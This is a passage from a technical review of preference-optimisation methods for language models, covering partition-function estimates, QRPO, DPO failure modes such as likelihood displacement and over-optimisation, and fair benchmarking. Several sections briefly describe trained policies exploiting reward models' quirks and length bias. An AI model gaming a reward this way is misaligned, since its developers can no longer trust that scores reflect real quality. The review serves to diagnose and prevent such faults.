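Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied trajectory balance to mathematical reasoning and coding. Their partition network has three layers and takes the policy's internal representation of the prompt as input. They argue that PPO and GRPO concentrate on one way of solving a problem, whereas matching a whole distribution preserves several. FlowRL beat GRPO by 10.0% and PPO by 5.1% on average over six mathematics benchmarks, and its solutions were substantially more varied.

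FlowRL's target favours high-reward answers more strongly than the formula suggests, because Zhu and colleagues also divide the log-ratio by the number of tokens. For answers of equal length n, this has the same effect as dividing β by n. They use a reward multiplier of 15, which corresponds to β = 0.067 in the notation here, so for answers of 1,000 tokens the effective β is below 0.0001. The target is then practically the reference model restricted to correct answers, which still preserves variety because all correct answers to a question keep their relative probabilities.

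Whether the network learns Z(x) is another matter, because its best output, like that of DRO's V(x), depends on the current policy. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, use the policy that wrote the responses, π_old, as the reference, and find that the best output satisfies

β log Z_φ(x) = p(x) + β KL(π_old ‖ π_θ),

where p(x) is the old policy's success rate on the question. In their runs the average of the last term stayed below 0.004, because each update changes the policy very little. The network therefore learns the success rate, which is the mean reward. For the question with 20% success at β = 0.1, it would output about 0.2 instead of 0.84. The equation would give 0.84 only if the policy had gone all the way to the optimum for that reference, and by then the next batch would have a new reference. In effect, a learned network of this kind reproduces Kimi's approximation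 at greater expense.

Kim and colleagues use this by-product in PACED-RL, which trains on questions with a predicted success rate near 50%, where there is most to learn. It also replays correct answers to the questions whose success rate the network predicted least accurately. On AIME problems, it improved on GRPO by up to 29.1% and on FlowRL by up to 40.0%. Since PACED-RL and FlowRL both train a partition network, the comparison between them suggests that choosing the questions matters more than normalising the target.

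In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the network by replacing its output with random numbers. Average accuracy was 36.19% with the random numbers and 35.61% with the learned network. They conclude that the network contributes almost nothing.

FlowRL's reward scaling probably explains this result. It subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the mean-reward approximation to log Z is already zero. In a group with 20% success, the rescaled rewards are 2 and −0.5, and the multiplier of 15 turns them into 30 and −7.5. The random numbers had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so they were small by comparison. If the test kept these settings, it shows that the network was unnecessary once the mean had been subtracted, but not that any constant would work.

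A useless network does harm only if it is unstable. In a public log of a FlowRL run, the size of the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps, while under GFlowRL it stayed below 6.2. Liu and colleagues attribute the large gradients to the network, which starts from random values and has only a few hundred updates to learn. But GFlowRL also clips unusually large errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

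In place of the network, GFlowRL uses the group's average of

r(x,y)/β − log(π_old(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

Liu and colleagues describe this as a Monte Carlo estimate of log Z(x), but it averages logarithms rather than exponentials. Its expected value is the RLHF objective for the current policy divided by β, which equals log Z(x) − KL(π_old ‖ π*), so the estimate is too low until the policy reaches the optimum. It is also far less noisy than the plain average because it contains no exponentials. As printed, the loss divides the log-ratio by the response's length but the estimate does not, so the two are consistent only while the policy is close to the reference model.

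Xu and colleagues describe an earlier method, trajectory balance with asynchrony, that also used a group average for the constant. GFlowRL applied the idea to larger models. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with GFlowRL reached a rating of 2048 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, 144 points above FlowRL at the same size. Training was also stable for a 235-billion-parameter model.

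### Changing the reward so that Z is known

Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO) makes Z(x) computable by changing the reward. Before training, the developer draws n responses to each prompt from the reference model and scores them. The new reward of a training response is its quantile R_q, the share of the reference responses that score no higher than it. A response that scores at least as high as 90% of them has a quantile reward of 0.9, whatever scale the reward model uses.

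If the original scores are continuous, the quantile rewards of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is true for every prompt and every reward model, so Z is the same for all of them:

Z_q = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

QRPO then minimises

[R_q(x,y) − β log Z_q − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]².

At β = 0.1, Z_q is 2,203 and β log Z_q is 0.77. Dividing exp(R_q/β) by Z_q gives the factor by which the probability of a response should change:

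| Quantile of the response | Target probability, relative to the reference model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.77 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 10 |

At β = 0.1, only the top 23% of the reference model's responses should become more likely, and the best should become about ten times as likely. In general, the largest increase is a factor of about 1/β. Matrenok and colleagues note that the optimal policy is close to drawing 1/β + 1 responses from the reference model and keeping the best, which means 11 responses at β = 0.1.

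QRPO's partition function is exact, but its quantile is still an estimate, so the method replaces an error that can be extremely large with one that is always modest. For a true quantile q, the standard error of the estimate is √(q(1 − q)/n), which is never more than 0.5 and is 0.07 when q = 0.9 and n = 20. The estimated quantile is also unbiased, unlike an estimated log Z(x), and it enters the target without a logarithm being taken.

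The quantile reward discards the size of the differences between responses. A response slightly better than all the reference responses gets the same reward as one that is vastly better. Matrenok and colleagues allow a further function f of the quantile, which changes Z to ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/β) dt. This one-dimensional integral is easy to compute for any reasonable f. But in preliminary tests, using the logarithm of the quantile did slightly worse than using the quantile itself.

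The formula for continuous scores gives the wrong normalising constant when answers tie. With a right-or-wrong reward and a 20% success rate, right answers have a quantile of 1 and wrong ones 0.8. At β = 0.1, the formula would make wrong answers 1.35 times as likely as before and right ones ten times as likely, so the probabilities would sum to 3.1 instead of 1. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate formula for such rewards, which gives β log Z = 0.88 here, but they did not test it. Even with the right constant, using quantiles shrinks the reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to the success rate, so the hardest questions have the least influence on the policy.

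A very small β creates another problem. Matrenok and colleagues got some of their best chat results at β = 0.0003 with a single reference response per prompt, so every quantile was either 0 or 1. The threshold β log Z_q is then 0.998, so at the start of training the push against a losing response is about 400 times as strong as the push towards a winning one, and the model improves mostly by unlearning losing responses. They saw such runs improve quickly and then deteriorate sharply. They recommend several rounds at a larger β with an updated reference model.

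They justify this by saying that N rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/N. That is true for a fixed reward, as with REBEL, but quantiles change when the reference model does. If each round measures quantiles against the latest model, repeated rounds have a stronger effect than the rule implies. For example, two exact rounds at β = 0.1 make the best response 100 times as likely, whereas one round at β = 0.05 makes it 20 times as likely.

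### How QRPO performed

For the chat experiments, Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods. They varied the learning rate, β and the source of the responses, and chose the best model on separate validation prompts. The reward model ArmoRM supplied scores for QRPO and REBEL and, in most settings, labels for DPO and SimPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

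| Model and dataset | DPO | REBEL | SimPO | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 46.3% | 49.2% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 39.5% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

QRPO did best with Llama, and about as well as SimPO with Mistral. Without the correction for length, DPO beat QRPO in both Mistral runs. Matrenok and colleagues report that QRPO's implicit reward is less tied to length than DPO's or SimPO's. Yet the Llama model trained on UltraFeedback won 65.6% of comparisons before the length correction and 49.8% after it, so it probably wrote very long answers.

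The coding experiment used problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. The same Llama model wrote 20 solutions to each of about 2,600 problems, and the reward for each solution was the share of tests it passed.

| Method | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% |
| SimPO | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 32.7% |

Matrenok and colleagues argue that QRPO wins because numerical rewards contain more information than preferences. REBEL's result is evidence against this, since REBEL used the same numerical rewards and did worse than DPO, which used only preference labels. QRPO's lead over DPO is also uncertain. It equals the tests for about three of the roughly 110 test problems, and on the validation problems the two methods were about equal, at 31.7% and 31.6%. The reported error margins come from repeating only the evaluation, so they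 exclude variation between training runs.

QRPO's extra work is generating and scoring reference responses before training. One per prompt was enough for Magpie-Air, about 98,000 in total, while UltraFeedback used three per prompt, about 183,000 in total. The 20 solutions per LeetCode problem took no extra work because they were also the training data. When the training responses came from the reference model, using more reference responses steadily improved results. When a stronger model wrote the training responses, one to three reference responses per prompt worked nearly as well as more, because most of the training responses were already better than the reference model's.

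### When each estimate is good enough

REBEL needs only two scored responses to the same prompt, and no estimate of the normalising term. An estimate is useful when each prompt has only one scored response, or when all the scored responses to a prompt may need to become more likely, or all less likely.

| Value used for the normalising term | Good enough when |
|---|---|
| Average of exp(r/β) over responses to the same prompt | A checker marks answers and about ten right ones are expected in the sample, or the rewards' standard deviation is no larger than β |
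| Average over responses to other prompts | The loss only uses it to weight prompts, as in VAR |
| Mean reward of the group | The responses are fresh from the current policy, or β is large compared with the spread of the rewards |
| Learned partition network | A prediction of each question's difficulty is useful in itself |
| GFlowRL's group average | The policy that wrote the responses is recent and the group is already available |
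| QRPO's exact value | Scores are continuous, the data are fixed, and only the ranking of responses matters |

As with DRO's V(x), an error in using the mean reward to estimate β log Z(x) does not bias the update on fresh responses, but it changes the solution on old ones. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the mean is s²/(2β) below β log Z(x), which is half a standard deviation when s = β.

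With the plain average, it helps to check how much of the sum comes from the largest term. If one response in 16 supplies most of it, the estimate is close to that response's reward minus β log 16. Drawing more samples will probably raise the estimate, but increasing β is usually a remedy that takes less compute.

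## Faults in training and how to detect them

Most developers train on pairs, where the normalising term Z(x) cancels and needs no estimate. But a loss that depends only on the difference between two responses' scores does not change when both scores shift equally, or when the probabilities of responses outside the training pairs change. Several of DPO's known faults come from this, and others come from the reference model or from training for too long. The training loss can keep falling while any of these faults develops.

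### When both responses lose probability

Suppose the policy starts from the reference model, which assigns a probability of 0.10 to each of two responses to a prompt, the chosen one and the rejected one. All other responses have a total probability of 0.80. The table uses β = 1.

| | Chosen | Rejected | All others | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.693 |
| After training | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.118 |
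| Alternative | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.118 |

The loss falls because the chosen response is now eight times as likely as the rejected one, but 0.11 of probability has moved to unlabelled responses. The last row has the same ratio and therefore the same loss, even though the chosen response has become more likely.

A fall in the chosen response's probability isn't always a fault. In the three-response example, A loses probability at the optimum even though annotators usually prefer it to C, because B is better still. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They class it as benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

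In their simplest experiment, the prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one word whether it agreed. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on that single prompt. They did this separately for ten prompts, and the table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over the ten runs.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen word | Notable gainers |
|---|---|---|---|
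| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

The pattern in the first row is harmless, though it looks alarming in a log. The last row describes a real failure, in which training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" taught it to say "Yes".

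The cause lies in how a model turns its internal state into probabilities. Each token has a vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the model's hidden state. A DPO step moves the hidden state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors are (2, 0) for No, (2, −1) for Never and (−2, 1) for Yes, where the first number represents negation. No minus Never is (0, 1), so the negation has cancelled. Moving the hidden state by this amount raises the score of Yes by 1, lowers that of Never by 1 and leaves No where it was. No can then lose probability to Yes. (Training also adjusts the vectors themselves, which favours No.)

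For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES. It adds up the hidden states over each response, takes the inner product of the two sums and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The chosen responses' log-probabilities rose when scores were low and fell when they were high, with larger falls at higher scores.

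Displacement did the most damage in safety training. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to every unsafe prompt, and labelled refusals as preferred over compliance. Both models already refused often, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. Training on these pairs with DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on the test prompts were similar.

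### Nearly identical pairs and added likelihood terms

Preference pairs that differ by only a few tokens are a likely cause of faults in training. If two solutions to a sum differ in one digit, the tokens before that digit have the same log-probabilities in both, so they cancel in the margin and get no training signal. After the digit, DPO raises the probability of words in the preferred solution and lowers the probability of the same words in the rejected one, although the contexts are almost identical.

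*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the remedy in *Smaug*, by Arka Pal and colleagues, who had observed that DPO can lose accuracy on such pairs. Their loss, DPO-Positive, keeps the chosen response's log-probability high by subtracting

λ max(0, log[π_ref(y_w|x) / π_θ(y_w|x)])

from the difference in log-ratios. The penalty applies only if the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model. With λ = 5, the loss for the trained policy in the first table rises from 0.118 to 0.323, while the alternative stays at 0.118.

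Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits between two responses did not predict displacement on UltraFeedback. Near-identical pairs could still cause displacement, because UltraFeedback's responses come from several different models and probably include few such pairs. A dataset of corrected mathematical solutions would be a better test.

Regularised preference optimisation (RPO) adds a multiple of −log π_θ(y_w|x) to the DPO loss, much as CPO does. In the safety experiment, such a term prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further.

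Both remedies have drawbacks. The likelihood term stays at full strength after the DPO weight has shrunk, so a long run gradually turns into imitation of the chosen responses, and the optimum is no longer π*. Filtering needs one pass over the data but has to discard most of it, because the benefit disappeared when Razin and colleagues kept more than 15%. They also note that DPO often improves general instruction-following despite displacement, so neither remedy is worth applying by default. The easiest precaution in safety training is to leave out pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply. Human-labelled data with responses from a varied set of models caused no displacement in Razin and colleagues' tests.

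### Too few comparisons to determine the policy

Displacement is possible because a finite set of pairs leaves most of the policy undetermined, as in the IPO example with a response that nobody judged. If annotators compare only A with B in the three-response example, DPO's loss is the same for the optimal policy (0.360, 0.587, 0.053) and for (0.038, 0.062, 0.900). The second policy's average reward is 0.162, far below the untrained reference model's 1.1. Enough comparisons between B and C would rule out the second policy.

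For real text, one preference pair per prompt fixes at most one ratio among the roughly 10^470 probabilities of possible responses. The rest of the distribution depends on the model's starting point and how the network generalises.

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, treat this as a flaw in the Bradley-Terry model. They replace it with a model in which a response beats all possible rivals at once with probability

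exp(r(x,y)) / Σ_y′ exp(r(x,y′)).

An energy-based model defines probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentiated scores. When the score is the implicit reward, this gives the distribution p_θ from the discussion of MC-PO, with a uniform proposal. Hong and colleagues prove that the likelihood under their model has a unique maximum, where the implicit reward equals the true reward plus a constant for each prompt.

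The comparison with DPO is not quite even, because the uniqueness theorem for the energy-based model assumes that the observed best responses follow the model's full distribution, which covers every response. With the same coverage and correct Bradley-Terry labels, DPO's optimum is also unique. With one chosen response per prompt, the energy-based likelihood has no maximum either, because raising that response's score always increases the likelihood.

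The practical method, energy preference alignment (EPA), is easier to defend. It adds mismatched responses, taken from other prompts in the batch, as extra negatives:

−log[exp(r̂(x,y_w)) / (exp(r̂(x,y_w)) + exp(r̂(x,y_l)) + Σ_j exp(r̂(x,y_j)))].

If a DPO run at β = 0.1 gives the chosen and rejected responses implicit rewards of 0.2 and −1.8, and two mismatched responses have implicit rewards of zero, the EPA loss is 1.020. If the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fall by another 15 while the mismatched rewards stay at zero, the DPO loss stays at 0.127 but the EPA loss rises to 2.137. The mismatched responses therefore discourage the model from moving probability to off-topic text, but a plausible wrong answer can still gain probability if it isn't in the batch.

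Hong and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with different numbers of negatives. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Negatives for each chosen response | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rejected (DPO) | 17.43% | 7.55 |
| 2 mismatched | 9.37% | 6.57 |
| 1 rejected, 1 mismatched | 21.14% | 7.29 |
| 1 rejected, 2 mismatched | 19.20% | 7.71 |
| 1 rejected, 6 mismatched | 16.63% | 7.57 |
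| 3 rejected (InfoNCA) | 17.30% | 7.50 |
| 3 rejected, 2 mismatched | 22.03% | 7.58 |
| 3 rejected, 8 mismatched | 24.54% | 7.19 |

A few mismatched responses clearly helped on AlpacaEval 2. In theory, more negatives give a better approximation, but with one rejected response, six mismatched ones did worse than none. The best number also differs between the two benchmarks. DPO with a constant margin added reached 22.33% on AlpacaEval 2 without any extra responses, compared with 19.20% for the standard EPA setting. Hong and colleagues call the extra computation and memory a major handicap, since the policy and the reference model must both score every mismatched response. Adding two mismatched responses doubles the number of responses to score for each prompt.

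### Restoring the missing regulariser

A rearrangement of the DPO loss locates the problem more exactly. Let u be the margin between two responses and p the share of annotators who prefer the first. Since log σ(u) − log σ(−u) = u, the average loss on the pair is

−p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u) = −(p − ½)u − ½[log σ(u) + log σ(−u)].

The first part of the DPO loss rewards the preferred response. The second part doesn't depend on the labels and is smallest at u = 0, where the policy keeps the reference model's ratio between the two responses. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) starts from this separation. If the second part were averaged over all possible pairs, it would keep the policy close to the reference model on every response. DPO applies it only to labelled pairs, so it doesn't constrain the rest of the distribution.

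Applying the regulariser to all pairs is infeasible, so proximalized preference optimisation (PRO) groups all unlabelled responses into one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. In the opening example, training raises the hyper response's probability from 0.80 to 0.91. At β = 1, the regulariser's two comparisons with the hyper response add up to 0.622 above their minimum for the trained policy, and 0.327 for the alternative, which gives the labelled responses probabilities of 0.16 and 0.02. PRO's loss is therefore lower for the alternative, whereas DPO's loss is the same for both.

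Real responses are much less likely than 0.10. One with a log-probability of −120 has a probability of about 10^−52, so the hyper response keeps practically all the probability before and after training, and its log-ratio stays at zero. The regulariser then only pulls each labelled response's log-ratio towards zero. With one label on one pair, and equal weight on labelled responses and the hyper response, the version of PRO for pairs reaches its minimum at implicit rewards of 0.53 and −0.53. The chosen response therefore has a finite target, as in NCA, but PRO does not control how probability is distributed among the unlabelled responses.

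In experiments with Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's dialogues, DPO's responses became much longer during training while its win rate fell sharply. With PRO, response length and win rate both stayed steady. The table gives results for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. For each method, Guo and colleagues took the best result over several values of β.

| Benchmark | DPO | KTO | NCA | PRO, pairs | PRO, single labels |
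|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 18.36% | 17.39% | 17.21% | 20.21% | 20.46% |
| MT-bench | 5.52 | 5.98 | 6.03 | 6.06 | 6.06 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 19.22 | 25.69 | 26.43 | 29.02 | 30.13 |
| ARC (science questions) | 61.77 | 55.38 | 58.62 | 61.26 | 59.81 |

The gain over DPO is large only on IFEval. Of the two remedies, PRO needs less computation, because it reuses the log-probabilities that DPO already computes. However, it adds a second coefficient, α, which sets the strength of the regulariser and can greatly affect the results. When Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good responses in the dialogue data, PRO won 5.57% of comparisons at α = 2.5 and 57.21% at α = 17.5. KTO, which PRO is meant to improve on, won 22.56%, so PRO can do much worse than KTO when α is badly tuned.

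### When the reference model favours the rejected response

Yang and colleagues turn their claim that DPO and RLHF are only conditionally equivalent into a requirement on the reference model. For every pair, it must satisfy

log[π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] > −(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))/β.

This rearranges the requirement that π* prefer the chosen response. The paper adds that DPO can get stuck on pairs that don't meet this requirement, because the weight on a pair shrinks before the model ranks the two responses correctly.

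The paper's proof that the condition is necessary starts from π*, moves some probability from the rejected to the chosen response, and shows that the DPO loss falls. The loss falls because the proof gives every copy of the pair the same label. With such labels, widening the margin always reduces the loss, even if the reference model meets the condition. The proof that the condition is sufficient instead assumes labels in Bradley-Terry proportions. The next table applies both kinds of label to both kinds of reference model, to separate the effect of the labels from that of the reference model. It uses β = 0.1 and a true reward difference of 0.5, so 62.2% of annotators prefer the chosen response. Each number is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

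| Reference model | Condition | RLHF optimum | DPO, 62.2% of labels for the chosen | DPO, all labels for the chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Fails | −5 | −5 | No minimum |
| 2 | Holds | 7 | 7 | No minimum |

DPO agrees with RLHF in both rows if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, but in neither row if the labels are unanimous. If the data has full coverage and the preference model is correct, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is still π*, no matter how poor the reference model is. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* reaches the same benchmark policy for DPO when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

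With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated the condition. This figure overstates the problem, because the test mostly measures which response has the higher total log-probability, and that depends heavily on length. The reference model's log-probability gap had a standard deviation of 46.69, while the reward difference divided by β averaged only 0.20. That average also implies a mean reward difference of 0.02, at which annotators would be almost evenly split, so these rewards are probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale.

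The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimisation, subtracts an extra margin inside the logistic function:

−log σ(βh − γ[1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

This cannot work for whole responses if taken literally, because 1/π_ref is about 10^52 at a log-probability of −120. With γ = 0.25, the DPO weight would be 1 on every pair throughout training, as in the unlikelihood training that Rafailov and colleagues abandoned. When Yang and colleagues interpret the loss, they set the sum of the two inverses to 2, as if both probabilities were 1. The code therefore presumably uses a rescaled probability, such as an average per token.

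Whatever its exact form, the constrained method scored higher than DPO and SimPO on both benchmarks. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.57%, against 25.09% for DPO and 25.91% for SimPO. On Arena-Hard it scored 32.6%, against 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO, though its 90% interval overlaps SimPO's.

A second experiment deliberately damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from part of the dataset. Training then used the remaining pairs, and a newer judge scored the results.

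| Share of data used to damage the reference | Pairs violating the condition | DPO | Constrained method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.23% | 27.60% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.48% | 27.35% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 15.98% | 24.34% |

This is good evidence that an additional margin helps to overcome a bad starting point, but weaker evidence for this particular margin. Yang and colleagues found that it did better than a version of DPO that sets negative reference gaps to zero, but they did not compare it with the constant margin that worked so well for Hong and colleagues.

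The extra margin adds almost no computation, because developers can calculate it before training. But with it, training no longer optimises the KL-penalised objective, and it pushes the model hard towards the labelled order even where annotators are nearly tied. If the problem is a poor reference model, fine-tuning that model first is a more direct remedy, though it adds a training stage and requires good responses to train on.

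### Over-optimisation

A run can also start well and get worse. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026), DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped substantially with every base model tested. Hong and colleagues, who scored their model five times per epoch, found that DPO's scores declined rapidly after the first epoch, while EPA's peaked at the end of the second and then declined more slowly.

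One cause is that when the labels for a pair are unanimous, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. IPO prevents this by giving the margin a finite target. The other cause is thin coverage, where the data contain almost no information about some responses. DPO still treats the fitted reward as exact, so training raises the probability of those whose reward is overestimated.

Theorists measure coverage with a concentrability coefficient. For a policy π and one prompt x, it is the sum over responses y of π(y|x)²/π_data(y|x), where π_data is the distribution that supplied the responses. Suppose responses A, B and C make up 62.4%, 37.5% and 0.1% of the data. The coefficient is 3.9 for the optimal policy but 1,000 for a policy that always answers C. Guarantees for DPO depend on the largest coefficient over all policies, while those for a cautious method depend only on the coefficient of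 the policy it is compared with.

Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, does this with several models. It splits the preference data into L parts, trains a separate adapter on each with a slightly modified DPO loss, and favours responses to which all the models assign high probability. Suppose two models give A, B and C probabilities of (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). If we ignore a correction for each model's arbitrary zero point, PEPO takes the lower value for each response, (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and divides by the sum, 0.6, to get (0.500, 0.333, 0.167). Averaging the two models would have given C 0.30, because the second model gives it 0.5.

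The sum of the lower values is another normalising term that nobody can compute for real text. PEPO avoids computing it by using rejection sampling, as RSO does. It draws a response from one model and accepts it with probability equal to the lower value divided by the probability that model gives it. The acceptance rate in the example is 0.6, and it falls as the models disagree more. A faster approximation takes the lower value for each token and normalises over the vocabulary.

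With two or three models, this faster version improved and then levelled off, whereas DPO declined. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model at that method's best epoch. χ²PO adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. The last column shows DPO with a likelihood term.

| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
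| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are at most 1.6 points, so the ordering is fairly secure for these runs. The word "provably" applies to a much simpler setting, with separate parameters for every prompt and response. The theorem for that setting requires an ensemble of about 3.5 × log(number of prompts × (number of responses)²) models, which is over 7,500 for 100-token responses. The experiments support the more modest but still useful claim that a small ensemble helps.

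PEPO needs no more training computation than DPO because each model trains on only its share of the data, but splitting the data into too many parts leaves each model with too little. Generation is slower, especially with rejection sampling, which gave the best win rate. PEPO also produces no single set of weights to pass on, so it suits only the last stage of training.

For most developers, the first remedy to try is an earlier checkpoint. Validation loss is a poor guide for choosing one, because the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the best in Barla and colleagues' tests. Judging a few hundred sampled responses from each checkpoint works better. The final evaluation then needs different prompts, and preferably a different judge.

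### What to log

The loss alone cannot separate these faults, so the log should contain the quantities that the loss combines:

- **Chosen and rejected log-probabilities**, as separate curves, in total and per token, on both training pairs and a fixed held-out set. A curve of their difference alone hides displacement.
- **The margin**, with its spread across pairs as well as its average. It also helps to record the share of pairs in which the policy itself gives the chosen response the higher probability, which can stay low while the margin grows.
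- **KL divergence from the reference model**, estimated by averaging the log-ratio over fresh samples from the policy. Responses in the dataset cannot replace these. In the opening example their average log-ratio is −1.26, while a KL divergence is never negative.
- **The length of sampled responses**, and the share that reach the length limit.
- **Sampled outputs** for the same 50 or so prompts at every checkpoint, including some on which a change of meaning would be obvious, such as requests the model should refuse.

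| Pattern | Likely fault | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-probability falls a little, rejected falls a lot, samples stay good | Probably none | Continue |
| Chosen log-probability falls and samples change meaning or refuse less | Harmful displacement | Remove pairs with similar responses, then add a likelihood term |
| KL rises quickly while margins on held-out pairs barely move | Drift among responses that nobody compared | Lower the learning rate, label new samples from the policy, or use PRO |
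| Margins grow, but the policy still prefers many rejected responses per token as well as in total | Reference model far from the chosen responses | Fine-tune the reference model, then lower β |
| Training margins grow while samples get longer and judges like them less | Over-optimisation | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then raise β |
| Both log-probabilities rise and the margin stays flat | Likelihood term too strong | Reduce its weight |

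The patterns can overlap, and two of them call for opposite changes to β. If a run shows both a wrong order and declining samples, lowering β will probably make the samples worse, so changing the reference model is the better first step. Reading the samples comes before either change, because a drop of 20 in the chosen log-probability may mean that the model now words the same answer differently or that it has stopped giving that answer.

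## Comparing the methods fairly

Most results for DPO variants come from the people who proposed them, and each paper uses different models, data and baselines. The reported gains are often two or three points, and a different judge, longer answers or a better learning rate can easily produce a gain that large. Several teams have since compared the methods under common conditions. Their results suggest that, for developers with preference pairs, the choice of loss matters less than careful tuning and training on responses from the current model.

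### Three kinds of score

Chat models are usually scored by win rate. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the trained model answers a fixed set of prompts, and a strong language model judges whether each answer is better than a reference answer. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), which uses both benchmarks with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, reports a typical standard error of 1 to 2 points for its scores. On MT-bench, the judge instead grades each answer out of 10.

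A reward model can score many more responses at lower cost. But if it also labelled the training pairs, a high score may only mean that the policy has learned the reward model's quirks.

Mathematics and coding tests need no judge, because a program checks the final answer or runs the code, but scores still depend on formatting. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, before further training, scored 10.7% on school mathematics (GSM8K) when the program accepted only a fixed answer format, and 62.9% when it searched the text more flexibly. Training that only taught the model the format could therefore raise the fixed-format score by about 50 points without improving the model's arithmetic.

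### What distorts the scores

Judges and reward models tend to favour long answers. In the chat experiments in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), responses grew longer during online training because the reward model rewarded length. The researchers chose checkpoints by a length-normalised reward to limit this effect. AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for length, using a length-controlled win rate, and the correction can change how methods rank. In the QRPO experiments, DPO led on both Mistral runs before the correction but on neither after it.

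The choice of judge can also reverse a result. Lanchantin and colleagues compared online DPO with the reinforcement learning method GRPO on Arena-Hard. DPO led 60.1 to 55.0 when the judge was an older GPT-4 model, but GRPO led 54.3 to 50.4 when the judge was GPT-4o.

Unequal tuning is probably the largest distortion. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with many combinations of learning rate and β. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's total gain over the fine-tuned starting model was 176 points, or a 73.3% win rate, and the worst settings ended below the starting model. When a paper compares a tuned new method with DPO at default settings, the reported advantage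 may come from the tuning.

Copying settings from another paper instead of tuning them is risky. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best of nine settings on one preference dataset was the worst on UltraFeedback, for both the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. They ran each setting with only one training seed, so the exact rankings are uncertain. The ranking after 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, so a developer can use less compute for tuning by dropping the poor settings early.

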